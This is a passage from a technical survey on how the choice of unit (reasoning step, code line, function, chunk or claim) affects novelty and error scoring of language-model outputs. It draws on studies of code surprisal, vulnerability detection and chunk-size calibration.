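*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) represents each reasoning step as a vector, measures its distance from the nearest point in a region that stands for efficient reasoning, and averages these distances over the trace. This is the same average of nearest distances suggested earlier for claims, applied to steps. Traces with wrong answers were further from the region than traces with right ones. Distance was also related to trace length, so both may partly reflect how hard the problem was. A reviewer would still want to see the distance for each step.

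*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) looks for the first wrong step instead. Its detector, GeoReason, scores each transition between hidden states by its distance from a cloud of transitions taken from correct reasoning. It finds the error only if the wrong step's transition is the first to score high. The paper states that if a mistaken step leaves the hidden states looking like those of correct reasoning, no method based on their geometry can be sure to find it.

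In mathematics, steps that are new in substance may often look like ordinary algebra. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's hidden states when a question was followed by the right answer and by a wrong one. The hidden states were generally more alike for reasoning questions than for factual ones, possibly because wrong options in mathematics and logic are near misses with similar wording. A novelty score would probably have the same difficulty telling a new step from a routine one that looks similar.

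*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) reverses the comparison and measures how close each step comes to a region associated with errors, then takes the maximum over the trace. In Llama 3.1 8B, only a few attention heads (small components of the model's layers) separated wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Averaging over all of a model's internal vectors could hide such a localised signal. But finding the right heads required labelled examples of errors, and equivalent labels for novelty usually don't exist.

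### Agents and the TripletAD test

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or searching files. Its log already has boundaries because a result follows each action, and the two belong in one unit. The command "open the drawer" and the message that the drawer is empty are both ordinary, but together they show whether the agent found what it was looking for. Long results need care because a thousand lines of file contents can outweigh a one-line command in a pooled embedding.

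*TripletAD* (Wadhwa and Nath, 2026) used this unit to locate failures. Its data came from Who&When Pro, a benchmark that inserts one error at a known step into an otherwise correct agent trace. The study used 311 traces of household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and 899 traces of questions about videos (LVBench), and set aside 363 of these for testing. A small sentence encoder turned each action with its result into a vector, without the surrounding steps.

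TripletAD then learns a new vector space from groups of three steps. Each group has an anchor $a$, a second step $p$ with the same label as the anchor (normal or erroneous), and a third step $n$ with the opposite label. If $z$ is a step's vector in the new space, training reduces

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert z_a - z_p \rVert - \lVert z_a - z_n \rVert + 1\bigr),$$

which reaches zero once the opposite step is at least one unit further from the anchor than the matching step is. Every group contains at least one error, so the method reuses the few labelled errors many times. A final layer converts the position of a step into a score from 0 to 1, and the highest-scoring step in a trace is the prediction. Wadhwa and Nath left the steps after each error out of the training data because the error can spread into them, but they scored those steps in the test.

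| Method | All 363 traces | ALFWorld (93) | LVBench (270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripletAD | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSAD | 65.3% | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| SupCon | 64.8% | 79.4% | 59.8% |
| PReNet | 61.0% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| DevNet | 60.6% | 63.7% | 59.6% |
| CatBoost | 58.3% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Random forest | 56.8% | 41.5% | 62.1% |
| Random step | 35.6% | 3.3% | 46.7% |

*(Share of test traces in which the highest-scoring step was the inserted error, averaged over five runs. The first five methods are neural networks and the next two are ensembles of decision trees.)*

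The overall figure mostly reflects LVBench, whose traces have only two or three steps, so a random guess is right almost half the time. ALFWorld is the more informative test because its traces average 30 steps, and TripletAD still found the error in about four out of five of them. However, SupCon did equally well there, and TripletAD's overall lead over DeepSAD is only about 13 traces. Training one detector on both kinds of agent lowered its ALFWorld accuracy from 79.6% to 73.4%, which is some evidence for keeping a separate reference set for each kind.

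Who&When Pro tested language models as judges, and their best accuracy was 73.9% on text traces and 64.4% on LVBench. Wadhwa and Nath give these figures only for context. The judges had no training on the task, read the whole trace, and were tested on many more traces, drawn from 16 text benchmarks including ALFWorld. The clear difference between the methods is computation time, since TripletAD scores a step in 0.17 milliseconds on an ordinary processor once the embedding exists.

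TripletAD's main limitation as evidence for novelty scoring is that it learned from labelled errors. Each training trace contained one, which gave it about 218 examples from ALFWorld and 629 from LVBench. The same benchmark inserted all of them, so TripletAD may have learned to recognise how that benchmark writes errors. A novelty scorer has only familiar material to work from. All six baselines also used the labels, so the 68.8% does not show how often an inserted error would be the step furthest from normal ones.

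## Which units suit code?

Code has more ready-made units than prose or reasoning traces do. Lines and files are visible in the text, and a *parser*, a program that works out the grammatical structure of code, can find the rest. It produces a *syntax tree*, in which a file contains functions, a function contains statements, and a statement contains expressions. Tree-sitter, which parses many programming languages, is a common choice.

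| Unit | How to obtain it | What its score is computed from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The model's own division of the text | One surprisal value | What the whole expression does |
| Line | Split at line breaks | Average or highest token surprisal | The rest of a statement that runs over several lines |
| Statement | Parser | Token surprisals, or an embedding | The conditions and loops around it |
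| Syntax-tree block | Parser, with a size limit | Token surprisals, or an embedding | Variables and settings defined in other blocks |
| Function | Parser | Usually an embedding | The functions that call it, those it calls, and data types defined elsewhere |
| File | Already separate | Average surprisal, or a pooled embedding | Other files; averaging also hides single odd lines |
| Changed block of an edit | Compare the old and new versions | Surprisal of the new lines, or the change from old to new | The unchanged code that explains the edit |

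The last column matters most for embeddings, which are computed only from the text inside the unit. It matters less for surprisal, because each token's probability already depends on the code before it. One run of the model is also enough to compute surprisal at several granularities. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting code models, assigns each generated token to its expression, statement and function in the syntax tree, then combines the surprisals at whichever level the user wants.

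### Line-level surprisal

For a line $\ell$ with $N$ tokens $t_i$, each with context $h_i$, the score is

$$H(\ell) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid h_i).$$

This is average surprisal, measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. A token has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model assigned it a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if that probability was 1/1,024.

In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues used the same average on whole bodies of code to test whether programs are as repetitive as ordinary language. They trained n-gram models, which count how often each token follows the few before it, on ten Java projects, C programs from ten categories of Ubuntu software, and two collections of English. With more context, the average fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 for English, and went below 2 for some of the Java projects.

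To check whether Java's simple grammar explained how predictable its code was, a model was trained on each of ten projects and tested on the other nine. Surprisal was always higher on the other projects than on held-out code from the model's own project. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits, so a line that is ordinary in public code can be strange in one codebase. For novelty scoring, a project's own code is therefore a different reference set from code in general, and often a more useful one.

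Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, asked whether surprising lines are more likely to be wrong. They found 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects by searching the descriptions of past changes for words such as "bug" and "fix". They counted lines that a fix deleted as buggy, and compared 88,058 of these with about 58 million unchanged lines.

Their model combined two reference sets. One was the rest of the project, and the other was a cache of token sequences from the file under test:

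$$P(t \mid h) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + c}\, P_{\text{project}}(t \mid h) + \frac{c}{\gamma + c}\, P_{\text{file}}(t \mid h).$$

Here $c$ is the number of times the context $h$ occurs in the cache and $\gamma$ is a constant, so the file gets more weight where it contains more evidence. The model runs over each file in both directions, so a line's score depends on the code before and after it.

Buggy lines were more surprising, especially when the fix was small. For fixes that deleted at most two lines, the gap was about 1.7 bits, or 0.56 standard deviations. Including fixes that deleted up to 30 lines reduced it to 0.8 bits, or 0.26 standard deviations. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, those gaps would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.65 and 0.57. The gap probably shrank because larger fixes also replace ordinary lines near the mistake. Scoring the changed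 blocks of an edit has the same problem, since a 30-line patch may have only one line that deserves attention.

Fixes usually made the code more predictable. Because a fix often replaces one line with several, Ray and colleagues compared the average surprisal of each old block with that of its replacement. It fell by about 1.2 bits for fixes that deleted up to five lines.

### Adjusting for the type of statement

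A line's raw surprisal mostly reflects what kind of line it is. The opening of a `for` loop looks much the same everywhere, but class and method declarations introduce new names, which no model can predict well, so a queue ranked by raw surprisal would fill with declarations.

Ray and colleagues therefore found the smallest syntax-tree node that contained each line and compared the line only with others of that type:

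$$z(\ell) = \frac{H(\ell) - \mu_{\text{type}}}{\sigma_{\text{type}}}.$$

Suppose declarations average 6 bits of surprisal with a standard deviation of 2, and loop openings average 2 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5. A declaration at 7 bits scores 0.5 and a loop opening at 4 bits scores 4, where the score is the number of standard deviations above the average for that statement type. The loop opening goes to the top of the queue even though its raw surprisal is lower. This method calibrates scores against a reference for each statement type instead of each length.

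Ray and colleagues ranked all lines and measured how quickly a reader would find bugs in the first 5%. Ranking by raw surprisal was only 17% better than random order. Adjusting for line type improved the result in nine of the ten projects. Also weighting each type by its past rate of bugs raised the average to more than twice the random score, about as good as two established bug-finding tools, FindBugs and PMD. A novelty pipeline can use the same adjustment for type, but the weighting needs a history of known bugs and would turn the score into a defect predictor.

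### Larger models and vulnerable lines

Modern language models have learned from far more code than an n-gram model, but their surprisal is only slightly different for faulty lines than for sound ones. *ANVIL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on security vulnerabilities in human-written C and C++. Its system removes one line, gives the model the surrounding code and measures how far the original line differs from the model's prediction.

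The starting sample was 256 vulnerable and 256 ordinary lines. With CodeLlama-13B, surprisal alone had an AUROC of 0.518 when the model was given only two surrounding lines. The AUROC peaked at 0.604 with 300 lines and fell to 0.576 with 500, possibly because distant code interfered with the model's predictions. Counting the syntax-tree nodes in the line, which needs no language model, gave an AUROC of 0.556.

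Wang and colleagues then combined surprisal with that node count, a check for whether the model reproduced the line exactly, and the model's confidence in the first token. Fixed windows gave an AUROC of at most 0.615. Replacing them with the largest enclosing block of up to 500 lines, which is often the whole function, raised it to 0.663. Syntax-tree blocks may thus be more useful as context for scoring a line than as units to score.

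On a separate dataset of about 360,000 lines, the combined score reached 0.618, and surprisal alone reached 0.571. Three detectors trained on labelled vulnerabilities scored 0.496 to 0.518, no better than chance, on projects outside their training data. Within functions known to be vulnerable, ANVIL's three highest-scoring lines included a vulnerable one 31% of the time. The rate was 17% for the best trained detector and would be roughly 8% for random picks in a function of average length with an average number of vulnerable lines.

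At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, only 0.62% of the lines ANVIL flagged were vulnerable, or about one in 160, compared with one in 390 among all lines. Wang and colleagues accept that this is impractical for manual review and instead used the scores to choose test inputs for automatic bug-finding tools, which then found 9.4% more bugs in 24 hours. ANVIL often gave high scores to the lines next to a faulty one, and occasionally ranked them above it, which is a reason to show the reviewer some code on either side of a flagged line.

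A bigger model would probably not help much. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.610 with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.656 with 32 billion. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024), the smallest of three models located bugs best, and its scores helped most when used to re-rank another tool's results. ANVIL did slightly better on vulnerabilities disclosed after CodeLlama's training data ended, so memorisation is not an obvious explanation for its results.

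### Errors in model-written code

Reviewers here are concerned with model-written code, and human-written code is a stand-in for it. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) studied programs that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for up to 1,775 problems. When a program failed its tests, they had stronger models look for the smallest repair that passed. They counted each token the repair changed as wrong, along with any line containing such a token. This left about 1,360 programs per model, including correct ones.

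This study is one of the few that directly compare code units. It scores both tokens and lines, but the scores estimate error rather than novelty.

| Score | GPT-4o, lines | GPT-4o, tokens | Qwen, lines | Qwen, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (lowest in the line) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Agreement with five other samples | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

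*(AUROC for separating code that the repair kept from code that it changed. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors.)*

The choice of score affected AUROC much more than the choice between tokens and lines. Moving from tokens to lines changed AUROC by at most 0.04, while moving from token probability to a probe changed it by up to 0.28. Token probability did badly because a model can assign high probability to a wrong line. The probe was trained on labelled errors, and its lead disappeared on unfamiliar material. When Gros and Devanbu trained it on the other datasets and tested it on tasks from real GitHub projects, its line-level AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.63, compared with 0.75 for agreement with other samples.

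That agreement score is close to a novelty score. Its reference set is five more answers to the same prompt, and each token's score is based on how many of the five retain it. A line's score is the average of its tokens' scores. The earlier *R-U-SURE?* (2023) applied the same idea to syntax-tree units. It sampled 31 versions of a code suggestion and marked the parts of the tree that a user would probably edit.

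Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared lines with whole programs, again using probes. The best whole-program probe had an AUROC of 0.90. Finding wrong lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder, but in programs already known to be wrong, the three highest-scoring lines included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. Klassert recommends screening whole programs first and ranking lines only within the suspicious ones. This order suits error detection because a wrong program contains a wrong line by definition. When scoring novelty, it could discard a program with one unusual line if that line didn't change the program's overall score.

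Even a line can be too large. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that a few tokens often decide whether a program works, and averaging over the whole output hides them. It averages only the $K$ most uncertain tokens:

$$U_K = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} H_{(k)},$$

where $H_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Wang and colleagues give an example at the level of a line. If the model expects `if(a>0)` and the code has `if(a>=0)`, the single extra character can cause a read outside an array, but it adds little to the line's average. Tokens are still poor units for a reviewer, who needs at least the whole condition to judge the comparison sign. Scoring a statement by its most surprising token keeps the signal and gives the reviewer something readable.

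### Functions and chunks along the syntax tree

A function is often the smallest piece of code whose purpose a reader can name, so it is a natural unit for embeddings. A parser extracts each function, and a code-embedding model turns it into a vector for a nearest-neighbour score. This can recognise a familiar task even when the code is written differently, but pooling the token vectors into one dilutes the effect of a single unusual argument.

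Length limits can make the problem worse. LineVul, one of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested, reads at most 512 tokens of a function and discards the rest. Its input contained only 455 of the 924 vulnerable lines, so the other 469 could not have affected its output. An embedding model with the same limit would embed only the start of a long function.

Chunking along the syntax tree handles long functions and files better. It starts at the top of the tree with a maximum chunk size, turns each node that fits into a chunk, splits larger nodes into their children, and merges small neighbours until the chunk is full. A long function might become three chunks that each hold complete loops or conditions. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) also describes the alternative of a fixed-size sliding window, which ignores code structure and can overlap with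 the next window. It works on any text but can start in the middle of a statement.

The evidence for tree-based chunks comes from code search, where a tool retrieves pieces of a codebase to help a model write new code. *cAST* (2025) found that tree-based chunks beat fixed-size ones. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the share of relevant code among the top five results rose by 4.3 percentage points on one benchmark, and the share of programming tasks solved on the first attempt rose by 2.67 points on another. These gains are modest, and the experiments measured only search and generation. Cleaner boundaries should also help nearest-neighbour novelty scoring, because it too depends on finding the closest match to a piece of code.

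In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect vulnerable functions and vulnerable lines in seven programming languages. Their best system, a fine-tuned GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt, classified functions with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the best smaller model. On lines it had an F-score of 0.66. These scores don't show which unit is better, because half the functions in the first test were vulnerable, while the line test used only vulnerable functions, in which about one line in seven was marked as vulnerable. Finding vulnerable lines in ordinary code is much harder than in this test.

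Neither ANVIL nor the naturalness studies compared a line's novelty score with the score of the statement or function containing it. Arguments for any particular code unit therefore rely on evidence from related tasks and on how the scores behave in examples.

### A download with certificate checking switched off

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that downloads a software update, and the model writes this Python code:

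```python
def download_update(url, path):
    response = requests.get(
        url,
        timeout=30,
        verify=False,
    )
    response.raise_for_status()
    with open(path, "wb") as file:
        file.write(response.content)
```

Setting `verify=False` turns off the certificate check that confirms the server belongs to the expected site, so anyone who can interfere with the connection could supply a different file.

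The argument `verify=False` is common in public code, for example in tests and quick scripts. Checking is on by default, so people who write `verify=` mostly do it to change the setting. Most of the surprisal therefore falls on `verify`, and little on `False`.

An invented example shows how its score would depend on the unit. Every word and symbol counts as one token. A model trained on public code assigns 5 bits to `verify`, 1 bit to `False`, 0 bits to the equals sign and comma next to them, and 0.5 bits to every other token. A second model, which has learned from a project that never turns checking off, assigns 10 bits to `verify`.

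| Unit containing `verify=False` | Tokens | Average, public-code model | Average, project model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 4 | 1.50 bits | 2.75 bits |
| The whole call to `requests.get` | 17 | 0.74 bits | 1.03 bits |
| The function | 48 | 0.58 bits | 0.69 bits |

The dangerous argument barely affects the function's average with either model. The line's average stands out more, particularly against the project's own code, but it depends on layout. If the model had written the call on one line, that line would average 0.78 bits with the public-code model, about half the current line's average, even though the program would behave the same. The most surprising token scores 5 bits in either layout. Scoring a statement by its highest token is therefore safer than scoring a line by its average.

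Compare a harmless line that the model might have added:

```python
digest = hashlib.blake2b(response.content, digest_size=32, person=b"fw-update").hexdigest()
```

This line computes a fingerprint of the file, with a label that keeps it distinct from fingerprints made for other purposes. The call is correct but rare. If `blake2b`, `digest_size`, `person` and the label have surprisals of 6, 3, 9 and 15 bits, and the other 18 tokens have 0.5 bits each, the line averages 1.9 bits per token. With the public-code model, the harmless line therefore scores as more novel than the dangerous one.

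In real code, Ray and colleagues found a wrong line that scored low because the project already contained it. A programmer had copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The correction raised surprisal by 5.75 bits. They also found a correct line that introduced a new logging object and scored high because the project had nothing like it.

It would also be difficult to detect the flaw in the download function with embeddings. The fragment `verify=False,` resembles many other settings, and the function resembles other functions that download files. The combination is unusual because the function downloads software to install without checking where it came from. Comparing the function with the project's other download functions could reveal this by showing which parts have no counterpart in them. Resampling could also reveal it. If five more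 answers to the same prompt all leave checking on, none of them contains `verify=False`, so it gets the lowest possible agreement. This would fail if the model habitually switches checking off, because all the answers would then contain the same flaw.

### Where splitting code goes wrong

A parser needs complete code in a known language, but a model's output may be a fragment, mix two languages or stop halfway through a function. Tree-sitter can return a partial tree for broken code, but the damaged region may have no usable functions or statements. Even on real project code, when two researchers from Shu and colleagues' team checked 377 samples of Tree-sitter's output by hand, one accepted only 93% and the other 92%. Where parsing fails, splitting the output into lines allows it to be scored anyway. Those lines need their own comparison group because they would score differently from whole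 statements.

Boilerplate, such as licence notices, imports and routine set-up, is so repetitive that it lowers the average novelty score of any file or function containing it. Removing known templates before scoring avoids this. But if the reference set lacks a particular licence notice or library import, the scorer will flag it in every output that contains it, so identical flags should be grouped.

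Renaming variables can make copied code look new. Changing `total` to `acc` throughout a function alters many tokens but not what the function does. *AdaDec* (2025), which studies where generated programs depart from correct ones, removes identifiers and comments before comparing syntax trees. Novelty scoring could do the same, but in the download function this would remove the name `verify`, making that argument indistinguishable from any other set to `False`. Replacing only the names the program defines, and keeping those of library functions and their arguments, avoids this problem.

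Chat models usually surround code with prose, and the code itself contains comments. A scorer that treats all of this as one kind of text will rate English as unusual next to Python, or the reverse. Markers often make the code sections easy to separate, and prose and code can then each have their own reference set. Hindle and colleagues and Shu and colleagues deleted comments before their experiments. Deleting them before review would be a mistake, because a comment may state the function's purpose or contain the one instruction that an expert ought to see.

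Some faults, such as a missing security check, have no text to score. A line-level score can catch them only if the missing code makes a neighbouring line surprising. This happened in one of Ray and colleagues' examples, where a line that created a directory without testing for failure scored 9.2 bits, then 5.3 once the programmer added the test. Shu and colleagues could label a line in only 8,134 of 10,133 vulnerable functions, mostly because the fixes for the others only added code, and they had to leave the rest out of their line-level data. A patch that only deletes a check has no new lines to score either, so the pipeline has to rescore the code on either side of the deletion.

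Other faults arise only from how functions interact. *VULPO* (2025) describes one in a Linux driver. A function gets text from a helper and uses it without checking that the helper returned any. The helper calls another function that can return nothing when memory runs out. Each function looks ordinary on its own. Qwen3-4B consistently judged the calling function safe when given only that function, but could identify the fault when the prompt also included the helper's code. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a function that reads one character from a buffer, which is harmless unless the code that calls it has already moved past the buffer's end.

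Such cases may be the rule among vulnerabilities. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and found that identifying the fault always required information from outside the function. Between 40% and 47% of the cases depended on the values other code passed in. For novelty scoring, a unit containing a function and those it calls would at least include the relevant combination, but averaging over so much text would weaken any signal. Adding more code may not be enough, since *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that supplying context indiscriminately did little to solve the problem for vulnerability detectors. A more selective approach is to score each call together with the parts of the called function that determine its result, such as the line that can return nothing.

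## How does the choice of unit change what is flagged?

Dividing an output differently can change which parts reach a reviewer, even if the text, reference set and novelty scoring method stay the same. The result depends on both the size of the units and where their boundaries fall. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Grouping the same people or events into different areas can produce a different map or statistic. *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) distinguishes the scale effect, which comes from using fewer, larger areas, from the zoning effect, which comes from moving the borders while keeping the number of areas the same.

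Both effects appear in a text of six sentences whose novelty scores are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1. Suppose a larger unit's score is the average of its sentences' scores, and any unit that scores above 3 is flagged.

| Units | Scores | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Pairs, starting at the first sentence | 1, 4, 1 | 1 |
| Pairs, starting at the second sentence, with one sentence left over at each end | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 0 |
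| Halves | 2, 2 | 0 |

The two sets of pairs differ only in their starting point, but only one produces a flag. Overlapping windows solve this. If a new pair starts at every sentence, one pair always contains both odd sentences. However, this creates nearly as many units as there are sentences and sometimes produces several flags for one passage.

The average over the six sentences is 2 however they are grouped. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) similarly found that grouping in simulated maps had a strong effect on variances but no substantial effect on means. Changing the unit may therefore leave a model's average novelty about the same but completely change the review queue, because the queue depends on extreme scores.

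### How measured novelty moves with chunk size

The fullest evidence on how chunk size affects measured novelty comes from Davydov and colleagues, who scored the outputs of SmolLM and SmolLM2 at ten chunk sizes, from 50 to 500 tokens. For each output, they retrieve 100 training passages, which are 512 tokens long and overlap by 50. They compare the output with these passages chunk by chunk and divide each similarity by the median for held-out human text of the same chunk size. A result of 1 means that a chunk is as close to the training data as typical human text of the same size, and higher values mean less novelty.

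The method avoids exact word matching because long units nearly always look new by that measure. Suppose each word of a paraphrased passage has an independent 90% chance of matching the original. A run of 5 words then matches completely 59% of the time, but a run of 50 words does so only 0.5% of the time, even though the passage's content is the same.

Embedding-based similarity tolerates changed words, but its raw scores also depend on length. Davydov and colleagues checked this with the human text, which was absent from the corpus and so should have looked equally new at every size. Its scores still changed systematically with length, which they attribute to the redundancy of language and to biases in retrieval models, such as a preference for short documents. The number of possible matches probably contributes too. A hundred passages yield about 1,000 chunks of 50 tokens but only about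 100 chunks of 500, so a short chunk has ten times as many chances of a close match by luck. A single cutoff on raw scores would therefore treat short and long units differently even if they were equally novel.

After calibration, measured novelty still rose with chunk size when the models wrote from an empty prompt or a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text". The eight models came in two sizes, each with and without instruction tuning, and the only exceptions to the rise were the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models at the two largest chunk sizes. For every model, 250-token chunks were significantly more novel than 50-token chunks, and 450-token chunks more novel than 250-token ones.

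The trend was weaker when the models continued 1,000 tokens of human writing. For the four SmolLM2 models, novelty rose significantly between 250 and 450 tokens but not between 50 and 250. The human text showed no trend in either setting because novelty was divided by the human median, which sets that median to 1 at every size.

In some comparisons, which model's text was more novel depended on the chunk size. For example, with chunks of 50 to 300 tokens and no human context, the larger instruction-tuned SmolLM2 model produced more novel text than the smaller one. At 400 and 450 tokens, the smaller model's text was more novel, though only just significantly (p = 0.044 and 0.033). On a rewriting task, the smaller SmolLM model's text was more novel with instruction tuning than without it at 300 to 450 tokens, but less novel at 500. The paper reports hundreds of such tests, so a few of these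 reversals may be due to chance. Still, anyone who compares two models at a single chunk size risks reporting a result that would reverse at another size.

These results are medians, so they show how the typical chunk changes with size. A review queue consists of the least typical chunks, and the curves don't show whether the same passages would rank highest at 50 and at 500 tokens. Davydov and colleagues also intend the calibrated scores for comparing distributions, not for judging single outputs in absolute terms.

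### Chunk borders

Davydov and colleagues tested how chunk boundaries affect the retrieval stage. They took 9,518 training documents of 2,500 to 7,500 tokens and picked one sentence of 50 to 150 tokens near the middle of each. They cut each document into 512-token chunks and ranked the chunks by similarity to the sentence. The chunk that contained the sentence should come first. They then shifted all the boundaries in steps of 50 tokens and ranked the chunks again.

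The median rank stayed at 1 wherever the chunk borders fell. The average rank was best when the sentence came early in its chunk and about one place worse when it came at the end, because of a minority of documents. Losing one place matters little to a method that keeps 100 candidates, but a pipeline that keeps only the nearest passage would measure too large a distance whenever the right passage came second.

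This experiment moved the borders only in the reference texts. Moving the borders in the output has a different effect, as the six-sentence example shows. It can put two odd sentences in the same unit or group each with an ordinary neighbour.

### Familiar parts, unfamiliar whole

Comparing results across chunk sizes may also help detect novel combinations, where the parts of a text are familiar but the whole is not. Davydov and colleagues distinguish reproduction, where the training data already contains the content, from composition, where a coherent and correct text differs in meaning from any single training document. A text fits their description of composition if its 50-token chunks all have close matches but its 500-token chunks have none.

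One could therefore score an output by the difference

$$C(y) = \tilde{N}_{500}(y) - \tilde{N}_{50}(y),$$

where $\tilde{N}_k(y)$ is the output's average novelty in chunks of $k$ tokens after calibration. Nobody in the studies discussed here has tested this on single outputs. It relies on the property that hurt the nearest-document distance in the planted-claims test: facts that lie in separate documents don't add up to one close match. For someone looking for new combinations, that property is useful.

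Rambling would also raise the difference, because a text that drifts from one familiar topic to another has familiar short chunks and unfamiliar long ones. To see whether incoherence explained their trend, Davydov and colleagues read 50 unprompted outputs from each of four SmolLM2 models and removed the incoherent ones, which were between 0% and 16% of the total. The trend remained, but with so few texts this is only weak evidence that incoherence doesn't explain it. It is also little evidence about single outputs, since one rambling answer could still come first in the queue.

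### Rare wording and expert readers

Even a correctly calibrated score may not pick out what a reader would call new. Davydov and colleagues showed one person 149 pairs of correct answers, one from a base model and one from its instruction-tuned version, and asked which was more novel or creative. The person agreed with the score on 83% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the instruction-tuned answers were often fuller, and the person may have chosen them for that reason rather than for their novelty.

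The result was much worse for smaller units. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions from 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 written by the OLMo and OLMo-2 models. They cut the passages at punctuation marks and collected 8,618 ratings, including some from a smaller follow-up with newer models. Each rating recorded whether the expression made sense on its own, made sense in its context, and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

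To measure how rare the wording was, the researchers found the longest sequence before each word that occurred in the OLMo models' training data, then calculated how often that word came next. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds that an expression was rated creative. But expressions in the rarest quarter were rated creative in only about 9% of their ratings, and about 7% of all ratings judged an expression novel. A flag based on rare wording would therefore find creative expressions only a little more often than a random pick.

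The score also missed many creative expressions. About a quarter of them had wording more common than average. "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses some of the most common words in English, but one writer found it a creative way to show the narrator's emotional distance from his partner.

In the OLMo models' text, but not in the human text, rarer wording was less likely to make sense in context. A list of rare phrases from a model may therefore include many that are merely clumsy.

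The separate ratings for sense and context help in choosing a unit. Of 2,783 distinct expressions, at least one writer marked 722 as not fitting their context, but only 274 as making no sense on their own. An expression that makes no sense can't fit its context either, so roughly 450 were faulty only in context. A score computed from the expression alone can't detect that fault.

### Claims and sentences compared directly

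The most thorough study that scores the same outputs at two unit sizes measures uncertainty rather than novelty. Bouchard and colleagues had five language models answer 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They split each answer into sentences using rules and into claims using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave about five claims per sentence. Gemini then checked every unit against the relevant Wikipedia article, and the study tested how well the uncertainty scores separated correct units from incorrect ones.

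The simplest score measures how far other answers support a unit. The model answers the same prompt $m = 10$ more times, and a small entailment model estimates the probability that each answer $y_j$ entails the unit $u$:

$$c(u) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, u).$$

Bouchard and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. Some match each sentence with its closest counterpart in every other answer. Others build a network that links claims to the answers that entail them, and measure how central each claim is. A third group turns each unit into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently.

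| | Biographies, claims | Biographies, sentences | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of any kind (AUROC) | 0.727–0.800 | 0.652–0.716 | 0.670–0.718 | 0.573–0.670 |
| Support from other answers (AUROC) | 0.724–0.794 | 0.652–0.716 | 0.669–0.718 | 0.565–0.670 |
| Questions about the unit (AUROC) | 0.618–0.654 | 0.646–0.690 | 0.555–0.590 | 0.549–0.633 |
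| Share of units that were correct | 65–79% | 35–53% | 68–74% | 49–58% |

*(Each cell gives the lowest and highest value among the five models. The AUROC rows use the best variant of each kind of score.)*

Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the best AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and never exceeded 0.716 for sentences. Claims did better in all ten, by 0.08 on average.

The last row shows that the labels changed along with the unit, so the comparison is not like-for-like. A sentence counts as incorrect if any part of it is incorrect. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were. If errors were independent and every sentence had five claims, 19% of sentences would have been correct ($0.72^5$). The observed 46% suggests that false claims tend to occur in the same sentences, although variation in sentence length could also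 explain part of the difference.

Novelty labels would change in the same way. Suppose that 2% of claims are new, that they occur independently, and that each output has 25 sentences of five claims. About 10% of sentences and 92% of outputs would then contain something new. Because most outputs would get the label "contains something new", it would be nearly useless for whole outputs, though still informative for single claims. Both percentages would be lower if new claims clustered in the same sentences and outputs.

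Sentence labels were also less reliable than claim labels. GPT-4o regraded a sample of the units and agreed with Gemini on 82 to 85% of sentences and 89 to 92% of claims. Wrong labels pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5. If both graders make mistakes equally often and independently, a true AUROC of 0.75 would be measured as about 0.70 for sentences and 0.73 for claims. This would account for about 0.02 of the average gap of 0.08. The researchers also removed subjective claims before testing but kept every sentence, which probably made the sentence task even harder.

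### Why questions favoured sentences

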